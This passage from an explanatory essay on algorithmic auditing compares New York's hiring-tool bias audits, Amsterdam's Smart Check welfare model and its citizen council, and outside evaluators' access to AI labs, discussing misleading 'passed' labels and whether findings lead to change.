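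The right to ask questions matters most when the standard is narrow. The New York law requires figures for sex and race, and nearly all the audits covered only those. A candidate who suspects that a tool rejects older people can't make the auditor investigate. In Amsterdam, the participation council could question the developers, and it raised the subject of age on its own initiative.

Experts also need to be able to ask questions freely. Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's team much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model design. OpenAI will select the employees Apollo can speak to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) say outside reviewers should also interview affected communities. They tried their method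 on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, though they designed it for experts.

Of these arrangements, only the EU's legally requires the audited company to answer findings in public. The company can reject a recommendation, but readers can then judge its reasons. Under the American accord, a board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, but there is no penalty if it doesn't. Amsterdam's participation council could only advise.

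### Audits that make a system look better than it is

A poor audit can do harm by leading people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. When New York's law took effect, some news outlets told readers that companies would have to prove their software was free from racial and gender bias. One supplier claimed its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the audit's public version did not state how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor reported that tools had "passed" although the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

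Some audits could hardly have produced a bad result. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and some generated random scores for invented applicants. Random scores treat every group about equally, whatever the real tool does.

A citizen can partly protect herself, without any training, by asking what result the audit would have counted as a failure. If nobody can name one, she should ignore the audit.

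Researchers could expose these weaknesses only because the law made employers publish some figures, so the weaknesses don't show that the city would be better off without audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, which the early headlines would not have led readers to expect. The misleading part was mostly the labels that companies and auditors added. A law could forbid them to write "passed" or "free of bias" and require them to put the missing data next to the result.

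### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Another objection is that lay participation takes up volunteers' time without changing anything. There is some evidence for this from Amsterdam, where the participation council heard a long presentation and deliberated before giving its advice. The city continued with the project for 20 months and discontinued the council in 2024.

The evidence supports a smaller role for citizens in developing Smart Check than the crucial one Openresearch.amsterdam credits them with. Their advice led the developers to remove some variables. The alderman later stopped the project over a concern that the council had also raised, but this came after a pilot and an expert's recommendation, and the alderman might have decided the same without the council. But if the city had followed the council's advice in 2022, it would have saved the cost of the pilot and spared some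 applicants an investigation.

Findings by experts often have little effect too. Kim and colleagues write that audits rarely hold organisations to account, partly because auditors concentrate on what a model produces and miss how the organisation uses it. When Gerchick and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, they knew of no enforcement action in New York and couldn't establish whether the hiring tools had improved. The audit reports often lacked the tool's version number, so a better ratio in the second year could have come from a better tool or just from different applicants.

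Amsterdam's own tests provide the clearest examples of findings that led to changes. The first set led the city to retrain the model, and the pilot contributed to the project's end. It helped that the city had decided which measure of bias it cared about, that the people who received the results could stop the project, and that the model was still experimental. A city finds it harder to switch off software that its staff have used for years.

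Volunteers' time is best spent on checks that the operator has to respond to. If the housing office must correct any refusal that conflicts with an applicant's payslips, volunteers can spend 20 hours checking the 412 refusals, and every wrongly refused household they find will get its grant. General advice on whether to use a fraud score is a riskier use of their time, because the city may not act on it. A city that asks for such advice should pay the volunteers and tell them beforehand what it will do if they advise against the score.
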